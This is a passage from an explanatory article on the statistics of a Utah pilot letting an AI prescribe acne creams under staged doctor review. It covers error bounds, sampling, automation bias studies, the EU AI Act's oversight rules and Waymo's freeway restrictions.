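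In the first two stages, doctors can therefore detect a system that makes a serious error in about 1 of every 100 cases, but they would probably miss one that does so in 1 of every 1,000. They would have to review about 3,000 cases from the second system to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one serious error.

Another limitation is that a first stage without serious adverse events is evidence about the system and two doctors working together, as in a call centre pilot where staff can step in. The agreement rate is better evidence about the system alone.

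But 100 cases measure agreement imprecisely too. If the target applies to one prescription for each of the first 100 patients, Nolla can have up to five disagreements and still meet it. A system with a true agreement rate of 93% would pass about 29% of the time, while one with a true rate of 96% would fail about 21% of the time. The target also counts a disagreement over two similar creams the same as one over a dangerous mistake.

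Nolla has more evidence than the pilot will produce at first. It reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, and Fadul mentions more than 10,000 cases tested before the launch. Ten thousand cases without a serious error would lower the upper bound on the rate of serious errors to 0.03%. But a 96% agreement rate allows up to 400 disagreements in 10,000 cases, and it doesn't show how many of them were serious.

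In the third stage, the number of reviews depends on how many prescriptions the app issues. If Nolla issues 1,000 a month (an invented figure), doctors will sample 100 of them. The first two stages take at least 12 weeks, which leaves about nine months. If one prescription in 1,000 had a serious error, about nine patients would be affected, and the sample would have a 59% chance of including at least one of them. Doctors also see every case with a side effect, so they should hear about errors that cause obvious harm. The random sample matters most for errors that patients don't notice or report, such as a useless treatment for a condition that only looks like acne.

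### A short list of creams

An error rate of 0.6% might be acceptable for acne cream, though it would be alarming for heart surgery. Nolla's system can choose only from pre-approved treatment plans that use medicines applied to the skin, so it can't invent a drug or a dose. The pilot excludes oral medicines, including isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne that can cause serious birth defects. Patients with severe or complex acne go to a human doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

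A patient who gets the wrong cream will often have irritated skin or see no improvement, and can stop using it. The list doesn't remove every risk, since doctors advise against some acne creams during pregnancy, and the wrong cream may delay the right diagnosis. But it limits the harm that most mistakes can do, so it is reasonable to start with less evidence. The Office likewise requires more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo.

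A short list also makes the sample more informative, because there are fewer kinds of prescription to test. If doctors review 100 prescriptions spread evenly over five treatments, each treatment gets 20. If those 20 contain no errors, the upper bound on that treatment's error rate is still about 14%. With 50 treatments, each would get only two prescriptions, almost no evidence about any of them.

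The Office's change to the Doctronic pilot addresses this problem. The pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. Prescriptions for a common blood pressure drug therefore no longer count toward reducing supervision of a rarely prescribed drug in another group.

### Why patient 5,000 may differ from patient 50

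The rule of three applies to later patients only if they resemble the earlier ones. The first people to try a new medical app may be younger, healthier and better at taking clear photographs than those who come later. Later patients may also have conditions that the first hundred didn't. Fadul hopes the service will eventually accept patients as young as 13, who would be a new group.

A high error rate in a small group of patients can go unnoticed in the first 100 cases. Suppose the system makes a serious error for 20% of patients with a certain skin condition and for nobody else (these numbers are invented). If 2% of the first patients have the condition, the overall error rate is 0.4%, and there is a 67% chance that the first 100 cases contain no serious errors. If the app later becomes popular with these patients and they make up 20% of users, the error rate rises to 4%, even though the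 system hasn't changed.

Acne creams often take two months or more to have their full effect, while the first stage can finish in four weeks. Doctors can say at once whether they agree with a prescription, but they may have to decide about the next stage before they know how well the first patients have done. If Nolla updates its system, the earlier reviews will be of a version it no longer uses.

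Nolla could address these problems by sampling more cases from new patient groups and returning to full review after a major update. With 1,000 patients a month and a fixed 10% sample, a group that makes up 1% of patients would get only about one review a month.

### Do doctors notice wrong advice?

These calculations assume that doctors recognise an error when they review it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that tested this in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The doctors, who all had training in AI, worked through six diagnostic cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, which they were free to reject. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

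The newsletter AI-Rx reports that doctors who received the errors averaged 73.3% accuracy, and those who received only correct suggestions averaged 84.9%. It gives the reduction as 14 percentage points, although the averages differ by 11.6, perhaps because the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups. The effect on the doctors' first choice of diagnosis was larger, at 18.3 points.

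If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases was about 62%, so the doctors resisted much of the bad advice, but far from all of it. We can't tell from the trial how much harm the errors did compared with having no AI, because the other group had correct advice, which may account for some of the gap.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* offers more encouraging evidence. When an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation, doctors' accuracy held steady, while laypeople's fell by about 21%. Together, the two studies suggest that doctors review AI advice better than the general public does, but not perfectly.

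Nolla's reviewers have an easier task in some ways, since acne is common and the list of treatments is short, but staying attentive may be harder. Half of the suggestions in the trial's error group were wrong, whereas a reviewer who has approved 95 sensible prescriptions in a row may look less closely at the next. Nolla needs high agreement to advance, and Fadul, who advises the company, is also on the team of doctors overseeing the pilot. The Office says it audits the companies and verifies their key figures, which should help if its auditors look at the cases themselves.

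Missed errors weaken the earlier bounds. If a reviewer notices only half of the serious errors and finds none in 500 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, twice the earlier figure. Having two doctors review each case, as Nolla does in the first stage, would reduce the share of missed errors from a half to a quarter if they missed errors independently, but it would help much less if both tended to overlook the same plausible mistakes.

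Nolla could measure this by adding wrong prescriptions to the reviewers' queue and intercepting them before they reached a patient. If the reviewers caught 40 out of 50, their estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval from about 66% to 90%. The state could then correct the reported error rate for the errors that reviewers miss.

### Article 14 and automation bias

The European Union's AI Act addresses this weakness of human review. Article 14 requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems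 must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 sets no limit on how many errors an overseer may miss, and it doesn't require anyone to measure the miss rate by planting errors. The doctors in Pakistan were trained in AI and free to reject its advice, but they still did worse when the advice was wrong. A company could therefore meet a requirement to make its reviewers aware of automation bias without making them good at catching errors.

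The requirement doesn't apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a set of changes the EU agreed in 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A system like Nolla's would probably count as a medical device in Europe, so the later date would apply. Nolla's pilot in Utah is due to end ten months before then.

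### When a few incidents should outweigh a good average

Waymo's driverless taxis have a far larger record than any medical pilot. According to Fortune (November 2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet on 11 November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

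The incidents hardly affect the average, so it is weak evidence about them. A car that rarely meets a construction closure could drive extremely safely for millions of miles and still fail at most closures. The relevant denominator is the number of closures the cars encountered. If they had encountered 20 and entered five (invented numbers), the failure rate would be 25%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 49%. Even 9% would be too high when workers may be on the road.

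Several cars making the same mistake at one road closure count as roughly one trial, because they share the same software. Every other car in the fleet may also have the fault, so the mistake tells us more about the rest of the fleet than one human driver entering a closure would tell us about other drivers.

An average rate of injury crashes is also weak evidence about the worst outcomes. Road crashes in America kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, even after 270 million miles without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the human average.

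A few incidents should therefore outweigh an average over many cases when they reveal a specific situation in which the system often fails and the failure could do serious harm. They justify restricting the system in that situation, and the average still applies elsewhere. California's decision roughly follows this logic, since it left city streets open to the cars. The ban on all freeways is broader than the fault, but a car may not be able to detect in advance where a closure will be. If Waymo's cars are also safer than human drivers on ordinary stretches of freeway, though, the ban will lead to more crashes among passengers who drive themselves instead.

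Utah's requirement of zero serious adverse events is stricter, because one event is enough to stop Nolla from advancing. In medical research, the term usually covers any hospital stay during treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. If each patient has a 1 in 500 chance of going into hospital for an unrelated reason during the second stage, the chance of at least one such stay among 500 patients is 63%, however good the system is. Before deciding, the state would need to find out whether the prescription caused the event and, if so, which other patients the system would have treated the same way.
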